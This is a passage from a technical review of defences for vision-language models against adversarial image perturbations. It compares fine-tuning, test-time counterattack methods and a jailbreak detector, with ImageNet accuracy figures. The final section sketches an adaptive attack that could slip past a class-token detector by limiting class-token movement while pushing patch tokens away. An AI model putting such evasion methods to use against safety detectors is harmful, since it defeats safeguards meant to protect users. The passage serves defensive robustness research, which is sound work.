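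The full version of AdvFLYP also matches the original model's features and predictions, according to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026). That paper's method, TRAG, limits how far each image's representation may drift from the original, and sets each image's limit based on how the text encoder responds nearby. Double Visual Defense, which *Beyond False Stability* (2026) cites, goes beyond fine-tuning by applying adversarial training to pre-training and instruction tuning.

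AdvFLYP, TRAG and the attention method all target zero-shot classification, where the class token determines the answer. Success at this task is weak evidence that a defence will work in LLaVA. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 4/255, for example, PMG-AFT scored slightly higher than TeCoA on classification (16.8% to 16.5%) but slightly lower on both captioning and question answering.

### Counterattack at test time

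Retraining an encoder always costs some clean accuracy, so other researchers have tried to repair the image when it arrives. (Longer reasoning is no substitute, as the tests of O-Attack showed.) Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed test-time counterattack, or TTC. The defender receives an image x′ that may contain an attack and adds a second perturbation c, chosen by

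max ‖ E(x′ + c) − E(x′) ‖  subject to a budget on c

TTC is based on the idea that an attacked image lies in a poor region of the embedding space, and that moving it out in almost any direction helps. It needs no labels or training. Like FARE, it uses the image embedding as its signal, but in TTC the defender searches for the perturbation.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, object that the two searches have different goals. The attacker raised the loss on the correct label, but the defender doesn't know that label, so the counterattack can only move the image's embedding away from its current position. Suppose the clean embedding was at 0 on a line and the attack moved it to 5. A counterattack of length 3 can end at 2 or at 8, and TTC's objective gives both the same score.

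The DOC method keeps the objective but widens the search. At each step it adds a random direction perpendicular to the gradient and averages over past steps. It also adds random noise to the image several times and measures how much the embedding changes direction. If the change is large, DOC treats the image as probably attacked and applies more of the counterattack. *Beyond False Stability* bases the same decision on how far the embedding drifts under stronger noise.

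The table gives accuracy (%) on ImageNet with an attack at 4/255.

| Defence | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 27.8 | 3.1 |
| FARE | 40.5 | 0.8 |
| TTC | 32.4 | 13.1 |
| DOC | 41.9 | 24.6 |

The fine-tuned encoders look suspiciously weak. Schlarmann and colleagues trained a small FARE encoder from a CLIP model of similar clean accuracy, and it kept 14.8% accuracy at the same budget under a longer attack. Compared with that result, TTC has no lead over FARE, though DOC still does. TTC also lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by 27 points because it alters unattacked images.

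A more basic problem is what the attacker knows. An adaptive attack is one that takes the defence into account. With adversarial training, any attack that uses the new encoder's weights does so automatically, because the weights are the whole defence. With TTC the attacker would have to look for

max L( x + δ + c(x + δ), y )

so that the image still fails after the counterattack. The attack that Jiang and colleagues define has no such term, so the figures above describe an attacker who doesn't expect a counterattack. They write themselves that existing test-time defences remain open to attacks designed around them. A different signal raises a separate doubt. TTC moves the image embedding, and for a model like LLaVA that says little about whether the patch tokens return to anything like their clean values.

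### Detectors that read the class token

A detector is meant to block attacks before they reach the model. In *VLMSHIELD*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) join CLIP's class token for the image to a text embedding of the prompt, which gives 1,536 numbers. A small three-layer network labels the pair as benign or malicious. They trained and tested the detector on 44,400 examples, about half of them jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model produce harmful content.

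They report that fewer than 2.13% of attacks from unfamiliar datasets and at most 1.41% of adaptive attacks evade the detector, while it accepts at least 96% of benign prompts. These are good results for jailbreak detection, where the prompt or the picture usually carries some sign of the harmful request. But in the attacks that this literature mostly studies, the user's question is innocent and the picture looks like a horse, so the detector has to notice the perturbation itself, which it was not trained to do.

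The class token may still reveal such an attack. The encoder computes it partly from the patch tokens, so pushing those away will probably move it as well. An attacker who knows about the detector could add a penalty for moving the class token while pushing the patch tokens away. It is an open question whether this modified attack would still do much damage, and testing it is the most important adaptive test for a class-token detector.
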